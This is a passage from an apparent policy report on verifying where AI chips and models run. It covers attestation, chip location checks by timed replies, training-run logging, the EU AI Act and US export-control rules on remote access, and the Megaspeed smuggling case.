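Nvidia's version is more relevant to rented machines, because the chip maker and the cloud provider are usually different companies. The H100 was Nvidia's first GPU with confidential computing. It works with a CPU (the server's general-purpose processor) that has similar protections, and a customer should check reports from both. Microsoft has rented out confidential virtual machines with H100s since 2024. The start-up Tinfoil uses Nvidia's confidential computing to serve open-weight models, and its customers' programs check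 the attestation before sending a request.

Engineers at Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, tested an H100 in 2024 and found that the protection slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the CPU and the GPU, so larger models, which spend more time computing, slowed down less.

Confidential computing can also make the provider's identity less important. A retailer that competes with Amazon might accept Amazon's machines if it could check that Amazon's staff had no way to read its pricing plans. It would still have to think about outages, and a government could still order Amazon to shut the machines down.

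### Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium

Since Anthropic also serves Claude on TPUs and Trainium, a proof that works only on Nvidia chips would leave out much of its serving. The three kinds of chip differ in who signs the report and what cloud customers can check.

| Chip | Who vouches for the machine | What renters can check | What the signature suggests about the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | Nvidia, for the chip itself | Chip and firmware, on supported models and clouds | Very little, since many clouds rent out Nvidia chips |
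| Google TPU | Google | As of late 2025, Google's confidential virtual machines came with CPUs or Nvidia GPUs, but not TPUs | Probably Google, unless another company runs the TPUs |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon, through Nitro, the system that runs its virtual machines | The software of the virtual machine that controls the chips | Amazon |

In 2025, Amazon added attestation for whole virtual machines, including those with AI chips. The Nitro system signs the report, which shows the customer what software started on the virtual machine but doesn't include a statement signed by a key inside the Trainium chip. However, Nitro is Amazon's own system, so its signature is good evidence that the machine is Amazon's.

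The disadvantage is that Amazon is vouching for its own machine. Nvidia is independent of most providers that use its chips, so its signature is a better check on them but does less to identify them. A customer who wanted both an independent check and the provider's identity would need an Nvidia report and a second signed statement from the cloud provider, tied to the same machine.

In 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for confidential serving that also covers AI chips that lack built-in confidential computing. With these chips, an attested CPU would control the chip and decrypt data only for approved software. This approach would be easier to extend across several clouds, but the connection between the CPU and the AI chip would also need protection.

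### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Researchers have repeatedly found ways around these protections. In October 2025 academics described TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. They recovered signing keys from recent server processors and used them to forge reports that passed verification. The attack also undermined confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs, because this protection depends partly on the server's CPU.

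Intel and AMD, which make the processors, exclude physical attacks of this kind from the threats they promise to stop. That is reasonable if the customer mainly fears hackers, or a dishonest employee who can reach the machine only over a network. The exclusion is a bigger problem when the customer is checking the cloud provider, because the provider has physical access to the servers.

A large cloud provider would risk a lot by tampering with its own machines to deceive customers, so its attestation is still useful evidence. A regulator dealing with a smuggler or a hostile state should rely on attestation much less. Chip makers can withdraw a compromised chip's certificate, but only after they learn of the attack. Apple tries to catch tampering earlier by taking high-resolution photographs of its servers' components before the servers go into use.

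### Timing a signed reply

An attestation report doesn't include the chip's location, so checking that requires another step. The most promising method uses a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay sets a maximum distance to it, because no signal travels faster than light.

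Suppose a company in southern Malaysia has bought 1,000 chips that it is not allowed to send to China, and a landmark in Singapore gets a signed reply from one of them in 10 milliseconds. If the signal travels over ordinary fibre, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Even over the fastest links, the chip could be at most 1,500 km away, and mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. The time the chip takes to sign widens these limits.

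*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the policy institute IAPS, describes this method as less precise than GPS but harder to fool, because an operator can delay a reply but not speed it up. GPS signals are also too weak to get through data-centre walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

The main way to cheat is to get hold of the signing key. Someone who copied it from a chip could use it in Malaysia to answer the landmark while the chip ran in China. Attestation and the location check rely on the same key, so one successful attack could defeat both.

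The costs look small next to the price of the chips. Transformer cites estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 new landmark servers, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total for the servers. The method's developers have demonstrated it on H100s with landmark servers rented from Google's cloud, so a full system might not need many new machines.

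Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timed replies with physical inspections, mailed-in chips, video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of the researchers, summarises the results. Only timed replies and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. The researchers still recommend inspections as a follow-up, since an inspector can see what is in the building.

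Timing hardware's replies can locate it to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An unexplained delay of only about a third of a millisecond is enough to cause an error of that size. This is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but often too imprecise to identify a provider. In northern Virginia, for example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have data centres within 20 miles of one another.

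A register of chips would help identify the owner. If it recorded that Oracle owned a particular chip and kept it at Abilene, a timed reply from the chip could support the recorded location. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central register, although for export controls rather than for identifying customers. The register would also have to record leases to identify the developer using the chip.

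### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced its own tracking software in December 2025 and now calls it Fleet Intelligence. A customer installs a small program on its servers that sends data to Nvidia about power use, temperature, faults and how busy each chip is. The program can also request an attestation report every day. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the software estimates a chip's location from the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can.

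Fleet Intelligence is free, and companies that rent chips can use it as well as those that own them. A developer that rents a cluster could use it to check that the chips are genuine and unaltered, if it has enough control over the servers to install the program. Nvidia has published the program's code, so a cloud provider can check what data the program sends out of its data center. Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but its attestation works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

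The tool was originally optional, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (firms that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chips covered, or explain what would happen to a company that refused.

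Nvidia says more than 100,000 chips are already covered, while Oracle agreed to buy about 400,000 for Abilene alone. The new requirement will also exclude most of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave are American. It would presumably apply to Nscale, a British company that supplies Anthropic.

The data goes to Nvidia and the company operating the chips. That company can use it in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia has not promised to share the data with those whose requests the chips process, so a bank using Claude would learn nothing from it directly.

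Google may already do something similar for its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relayed a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that Google's parent company tracks its TPUs across all its data centres to guard against theft. If so, Google could probably tell which site a TPU was in, but outsiders would have to trust Google's account.

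### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to ensure that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism", a way to detect whether someone has diverted them to a prohibited destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

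The committee's version does not require timed replies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the Commerce Department could choose any one of several mechanisms, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman objects that the owner could move the evidence before an inspection unless it was unannounced. The committee's version would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill.

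Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed including a group of chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text agreed by negotiators from both chambers. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported that day, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within the week. The requirements were therefore close to becoming law but not yet in force.

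In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill and has designed chips himself, said Nvidia's technical staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks later Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it harder to believe that tracking is infeasible, at least for a rough location.

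A second objection is stronger. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same either way. CSET's researchers agree that a location check can't show who is using a chip. It can help catch smuggling but does little about remote rental, which falls under separate export rules.

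The committee's version also covers only chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. It would not help anyone verify more about Abilene, New Carlisle or the Colossus sites, which are all in the United States.

### Weight snapshots from a training run

Attestation during serving can't show where a developer trained the model, because training ended earlier and probably used other machines. Someone has to collect that evidence during training. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this that later work has built on.

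Under Shavit's proposal, firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, compute the snapshot's fingerprint, and store the fingerprint or send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The developer would keep a training transcript of the data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and check whether their logged fingerprints matched the declared training run.

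Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a data centre has 50,000 chips and the developer uses 1,000 of them for an undeclared run, an inspector who checks 100 chips at random has about an 87% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. With 200 chips, the chance rises to about 98%. The method assumes that the inspector knows about all 50,000 chips and that a chip's owner can't erase its log.

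*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025), a review of possible checks, suggests that each chip should sign its snapshots, and rates this kind of logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away. A chip holds only part of a large model, so its snapshot is a small piece of the weights. Saving just the fingerprint takes almost no space, but saving the full weights takes much more. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so 10,000 full snapshots would fill 20,000 terabytes, even without the extra numbers that training software needs to resume a run.

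### Recomputing samples of the run

A developer could invent a transcript, so the verifier also has to test it. For example, the verifier can start from a saved snapshot, repeat the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and check whether the result matches the next snapshot.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, but repeating a sample can be enough to detect falsification. Suppose a run has 10,000 segments of equal length and the developer has falsified 100 of them. A verifier who repeats 300 segments at random has about a 95% chance of choosing at least one false segment, using 3% of the original computing. If the run cost $100 million, the check would cost around $3 million plus storage. A developer who falsified only one segment would have a 97% chance of escaping detection.

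Rounding differences between chips complicate the comparison, because over thousands of training steps they can grow until the two sets of weights no longer match. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in 2024 that a verifier can reproduce a run exactly on a different kind of Nvidia GPU if the trainer records certain rounding decisions. They tested this on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Current models train on far more chips at once, which makes exact repetition much harder.

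Secrecy is another difficulty, because the transcript contains the developer's data, methods and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes repeating the samples in a data centre that both sides trust. A verifier could also test whether an intermediate version of the model does unusually well on the data it was supposedly just trained on, since models tend to retain recent examples best. This takes less computing than repeating the training, but it provides only statistical evidence and requires access to the weights.

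In principle, the developer could avoid revealing the transcript by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct and reveals nothing else about it. Producing these proofs still takes too much computation to be practical. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million weights. A model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times larger, and its training takes many thousands of steps.

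Even a perfect recomputation does not show where the original training took place. It shows that certain data and settings lead from one set of weights to another, which would be equally true in Oregon or Ohio. To establish that a developer trained a model on Cloud A's machines in Oregon, a verifier would need several results that fit together:

- signed snapshots from the chips, matching the transcript;
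- a register showing that those chips belonged to Cloud A;
- location checks during the run that placed the chips in or near Oregon;
- recomputed samples leading to the final weights;
- a fingerprint of those weights that matches the model now in service.

Each part has at least been prototyped or proposed in detail, but no developer has publicly produced the full set for a leading model. The evidence also has to exist before anyone asks for it, because signatures cannot be added later if the chips did not sign snapshots during training.

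### Accounting for the chips' time

A verifier may also want to know that a cluster did nothing else, such as an undeclared training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes software on the machines that would issue a signed certificate for each job, stating how much computing the job used. A verifier who knows how many chips there are and how long they ran can then check that the certificates account for all the computing done.

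A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in June. If the developer shows certificates for 6.8 million, it has to explain the other 400,000. The chips may have been idle or under repair, but those hours would also be enough to run a secret job on the whole cluster for 40 hours.

This accounting could support a negative claim, which is otherwise very hard to prove. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility review of such mechanisms, lists proof that chips did not perform certain operations as a possible use. For example, a cloud provider could show that a cluster spent all of its time on serving and none on training.

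The certificates would have to describe the jobs correctly, which is difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that the software can't assume that data entering a cluster is training data, or that what comes out is the trained model. A developer could disguise real weights as harmless files. The verifier would therefore have to examine or repeat a sample of the jobs as well as add up their hours.

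Fleet Intelligence already collects some of the relevant data, such as how busy each chip is and how much power it draws. Thousands of linked chips running at a steady high load for weeks suggest training, while a load that rises and falls with office hours suggests serving. But these figures don't identify the model or the customer, and the two tasks would be harder to tell apart if a developer ran both on one cluster.

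More ambitious designs would put the accounting into special hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a "guarantee processor" that would sit beside the AI chip, encrypt and authenticate its data, and count its computations. If someone tried to open the processor, it would erase its secrets, perhaps by permanently blowing fuses. This would deal with the physical attacks that undermine today's attestation. However, it would require redesigning hardware that companies buy by the hundred thousand, and it would not cover the chips already in data centres.

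## What regulators can demand from developers and cloud providers

Signed snapshots and location checks would be convincing evidence, but no developer has to produce them. Regulators can demand simpler evidence, namely written records and answers to direct questions. They can ask the developer, which knows where its models run, or the cloud provider, which knows who rents its machines.

### Training records under the EU AI Act

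The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under Article 53, the developer must keep technical documentation on the model and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

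Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the documentation. The developer must record the computing resources it used for training (for example, the number of operations), the training time, "other relevant details related to the training", and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The list does not include the cloud provider or the place of training. An official could argue that both are relevant details, but a developer could reply that the items around that phrase are all quantities. A total also doesn't show how the developer divided the work between providers. If it did 2 × 10²⁵ operations with Cloud A and 1 × 10²⁵ with Cloud B, it can record 3 × 10²⁵.

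The Act requires even less information about serving. The only infrastructure that Annex XI mentions is what another company would need to build the model into its own product.

In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply. It includes a Model Documentation Form, which has fields for training time, the amount of computation and the energy used, but none for the cloud provider or the location. A developer that can't estimate its energy use because a "compute or hardware provider" has withheld critical information should disclose what kind of information is missing, but doesn't have to name the provider.

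The Code's chapter on safety and security, which applies to models with systemic risk, is more useful. Developers that sign it commit to keeping an internal registry of all the devices and locations where they store weights they haven't released publicly. Training and serving a model both require its weights to be on the machines involved, so a complete registry would come close to a list of every site that trains or serves a closed model. However, developers keep the registry for their own security and don't routinely send it to anyone.

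Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request a developer's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state a legal basis and a purpose, so it would have to connect a request for a list of cloud providers to one of the developer's obligations. Article 55 could provide that connection. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its "physical infrastructure", and officials can hardly judge that protection without knowing where the infrastructure is and who runs it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

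If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself through an API or other technical means, including source code. This helps little with location, because an official sending requests to an API faces much the same limits as a customer testing it. Neither article mentions inspecting data centres, and both are directed at the developer, not the cloud provider.

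Article 58 of the GDPR lets European data-protection authorities order controllers and processors, which can include AI developers and cloud providers, to provide information. It also gives authorities access to premises and equipment under national procedures. Text collected from the web for pretraining usually contains personal data, so an authority could ask a developer which provider trained its model, even if no subprocessor list names that provider. Enforcing such an order at a data centre in Texas would be much harder than at one in Frankfurt. Financial supervisors can also inspect critical cloud providers under DORA.

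### American state laws and a revoked federal order

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new model that gives details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar as amended, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Neither law requires developers to name their cloud provider or disclose where they trained a model.

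California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough capacity to train a model covered by the bill, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the later SB 53 left these duties out.

Developers haven't volunteered much either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, lists the compute provider among the things a developer should disclose. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 out of 100, and training compute was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

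In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report large training runs. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if it could theoretically do 10²⁰ operations per second, the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s at 16-bit precision. The duty would have fallen most naturally on the cloud provider, because a developer that rents a cluster doesn't clearly "possess" it. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalised the rule.

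### The case for checking customers

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for cloud providers. They would keep records on customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power, and report high-risk ones to the government.

Egan and Heim based their argument partly on the difference between selling chips and renting them. Once an exporter has shipped a chip, the government has little control over who uses it. A cloud provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut off access at any time, so the government could set more precise restrictions. Through the scheme, the government would also learn of large training projects that developers hadn't announced. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold high enough to spare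 ordinary customers and flexible enough to rise as models improved. They acknowledged that the scheme would work over the long term only if other countries adopted compatible rules, since customers could otherwise rent elsewhere.

A know-your-customer check identifies the customer but not what the customer does with the machines. Heim, Fist and colleagues propose using cloud providers as a second source of information, which would fill part of that gap because a provider can learn a fair amount about how its machines are used without opening the customer's files.

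| What the provider can observe | What it can infer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment records | Who signed the contract and who pays | Who is behind the customer |
| Number and type of chips, and rental period | The most computing the customer can have done | How much of it went into one model |
| Chip load and power use | Whether the chips ran steadily or followed users' daily habits | The model and its purpose |
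| Traffic between machines | Whether thousands of chips worked on one job | What the job produced |
| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Whether the machines were answering many small requests | The content, if the customer has encrypted it |

A regulator can check a developer's report using rental records alone. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days can do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations at 16-bit precision, or twice that at 8-bit, so the customer can't have crossed California's threshold of 10²⁶ on those machines. At 40% of the rated 16-bit speed, which is realistic for a large training run, the total is about 1.0 × 10²⁵, the European threshold. A regulator with that figure from the provider would have good reason to ask the developer for an exact one.

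Load and traffic are less reliable evidence of whether a developer is training or serving a model. During reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating answers, which looks like serving. To mislead its provider, a developer could also make training look like serving, or the reverse, though this would slow the work somewhat.

Privacy is a serious objection to these demands. Cloud providers promise not to examine their customers' work, and many customers chose a provider partly because of that promise. Providers could collect only billing and load data without opening customers' files, and a high threshold would exempt nearly all customers. But the few above the threshold have the most to lose, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with the developers that rent from them. A record of when a rival started a very large job, and on how many chips, is commercially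 valuable even if it contains no data from the job. Any scheme would need rules on which of a provider's employees could see the records, and it would be hard for outsiders to check that those rules were followed.

### A proposal that stalled

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identities of foreign customers. These companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and identify each customer's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

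The rule was still a proposal that December, when The Asia Group thought the department might update it by the end of the year (*Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes*, 2024). The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalizing the rule. The revocation of Order 14110 then removed the basis for the training reports, but the identity checks rested on an earlier order, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

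Customer checks have since returned as a condition of some chip export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on exports of certain chips to China, requires applicants to list remote users by ultimate parent company and to show that know-your-customer procedures are in place to prevent unauthorised remote access.

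### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could legally rent them in a country like Malaysia or Japan. The chips stayed there, and only the results of the company's calculations crossed the border. The export-control agency BIS concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through a cloud (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

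The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that gap. It requires a licence to export or re-export a chip, or to transfer it within a foreign country, if the party doing so has "knowledge" that the chip is for a data centre that will give certain customers a significant volume of computing. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5", which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule doesn't declare renting to be an export. The bureau reviews licence applications case by case.

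In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A company that asks sensible questions and receives convincing forged documents may still lack knowledge, in which case it hasn't broken this part of the rule. The rule also requires exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries.

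Suppose a data-centre company in Osaka orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a customer in Singapore. The customer is owned by an Irish holding company, which belongs to a group headquartered in Shenzhen. The addresses of the customer and its immediate owner raise no concern, but the ultimate parent brings the order under the rule. If the exporter knows of the plan, it needs a licence before it ships. If the Osaka company finds this customer only after the chips have arrived, the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must get the licence.

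The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so the Osaka company also has to consider whether a customer will resell the capacity. That can be hard to find out, as can who owns the customer, because ownership often runs through several countries. In August, the law firm Parker Poe (2026) warned of similar difficulties with a separate US rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. It found that no screening tool on the market could add up ownership stakes across the different blacklists, and that the GDPR and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might forbid companies from obtaining the ownership data that BIS wants. A data centre in Frankfurt could face the same legal conflict under the remote-access rule.

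An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. To rely on it, an operator has to know what its customer is running. The operator can't tell this from billing records, because recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, so it will mostly depend on the customer's word.

### How many chips reach the threshold

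A volume of computing counts as significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced this measure of chip power:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

Nvidia rates the version of the H100 for large servers at about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Multiplying 989 by the bit length gives a TPP of 15,824. At 8-bit precision the chip is twice as fast but the bit length is half, so the TPP is about the same. Nvidia's data sheets often give speeds twice as high by assuming that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, but TPP excludes this shortcut. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs.

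| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 (2024) | About 36,000 | About 334 |

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the new rule formally removes, exempted up to 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That was about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new figure.

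A cluster of 759 H100s is very small by the standards of leading developers. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips would need about 385 days to do 10²⁵ operations, and the Abilene site has the computing power of about a million H100s. But a threshold set at the scale of Abilene would miss clusters that can train models like DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that V3's main training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. A cluster of just over 759 H100s could repeat that training in about five months.

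The rule also counts capacity regardless of its use, so it applies to both training and serving. By contrast, the regimes that *Beyond Training* compared all tied their duties to training.

Operators have to add up access across "linked data centers", sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Osaka company rents its Singapore customer only 700 H100s, the total is about 11.1 million TPP, and the rule doesn't apply. If it rents the same customer another 100 at a linked site in Fukuoka, the total rises to about 12.7 million, and the rule applies. The obvious way around the limit is to split the work between unrelated providers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators of several sites to consider whether BIS might treat their sites as one, and whether to serve customers from the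 listed countries on separate machines. It also lists the threshold and the method of adding up access as key subjects for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

### Past deployments and the 90-day deadline

A data centre that was giving such customers more than the threshold before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Operators that depend on Nvidia's next generation of chips will probably take that threat seriously.

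Operators may reasonably object that they did nothing wrong. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments as "significant but contestable". The dispute depends on two easily confused requirements, one about who receives the chips and one about who rents them.

Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country, even if the company itself is elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule later moved this requirement to a different part of the export rules, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, companies could easily have concluded that the headquarters test had gone too. A year later, the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License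 Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that exporters still needed a licence. It also allowed genuine data-centre operators that already had such chips, and otherwise followed the rules, to keep using them until further notice, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

That guidance concerned chips sent to Chinese-owned companies. If a Chinese group owned a data centre in Malaysia and received chips in 2024 without a licence, the government has a fairly strong case. If a Malaysian company owned the data centre and rented the chips to a Chinese customer, BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 favour the operator, because they treated renting as outside the export rules. A regulator that now calls the rental unlawful from the start would have to explain why those opinions didn't apply.

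The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but its press release for this one, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

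### What the rule leaves open

The rule applies to chips that leave the United States or move within another country. A Chinese company that rents chips in Oregon uses hardware that nobody has exported, so BIS's older position still seems to protect the provider. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export-control authority to remote access (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the bill is meant to cover some foreign access to computers in the United States, which would require more know-your-customer checks.

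The rule's main effect on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic is indirect. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. OpenAI's July 2026 subprocessor list includes Malaysia and Brazil among Oracle's locations, so BIS should receive reports when Oracle gets new chips there. Those reports would concern the company receiving the chips, and BIS might still not know which of the chips Oracle rents to OpenAI.

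A licence application under the remote-access rule could let BIS check more of a hosting claim. It would identify the data centre, its operator and the customer's ultimate parent, and state roughly how much computing the customer gets. BIS would not learn which model or task the computing was for unless it asked during its review. The public would probably learn none of this, since US law generally keeps licence applications confidential.

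### Megaspeed and the limits of ownership checks

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia within a few years, and its case has shaped the debate about the new rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whose ties to a former Megaspeed executive have drawn wide attention. Much of what people believe about the company remains unproven.

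| Claim about Megaspeed | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It began as part of a Chinese gaming company and changed owners twice | Thairath Online | Reported fact |
| It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 | C4ADS | Reported fact |
| Its declared data-centre capacity did not match its imports | Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg | Reported fact, with no proof of where the hardware went |
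| Its ultimate owners may have ties to China | C4ADS | Suspicion |
| It helped Chinese companies get around export controls | Officials and others, in The New York Times | Allegation under investigation |
| A business partner concealed orders for it and for Chinese customers | US prosecutors | Criminal charge, not yet proved |

Megaspeed's ownership history shows why a headquarters test is difficult to apply. According to the Thai news site Thairath Online, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, the Chinese gaming company 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. That company sold the business on in November 2023. The buyer was a shell company in Singapore, and its owner, a Singaporean named Tan Yong Pong, now runs Megaspeed as chief executive. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

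BIS's headquarters test took effect on 17 November of the same year. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but anyone who checked the owner's nationality after the sale would have found that the owner was Singaporean. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia denied Megaspeed had any ties to China. Someone relying on share registers could give that answer in good faith, because a register records who owns the shares, not who provided the money or gives the orders.

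Megaspeed's accounts contained a better warning. The company had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, but C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, attributes imports worth about 800 times as much to it over four years. A bank would normally want to know where such a company's money came from. It could have come from a legitimate lender or a customer paying in advance, but the source would have indicated who the chips were really for.

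Another warning was the gap that Tom's Hardware described between Megaspeed's declared data centre capacity and the volume of hardware it had bought. If a company buys far more chips than it has room and power for, it may be waiting for new buildings, or some of the chips may be elsewhere. Comparing deliveries with electrical capacity, as outside researchers do for American sites, could have raised this question early.

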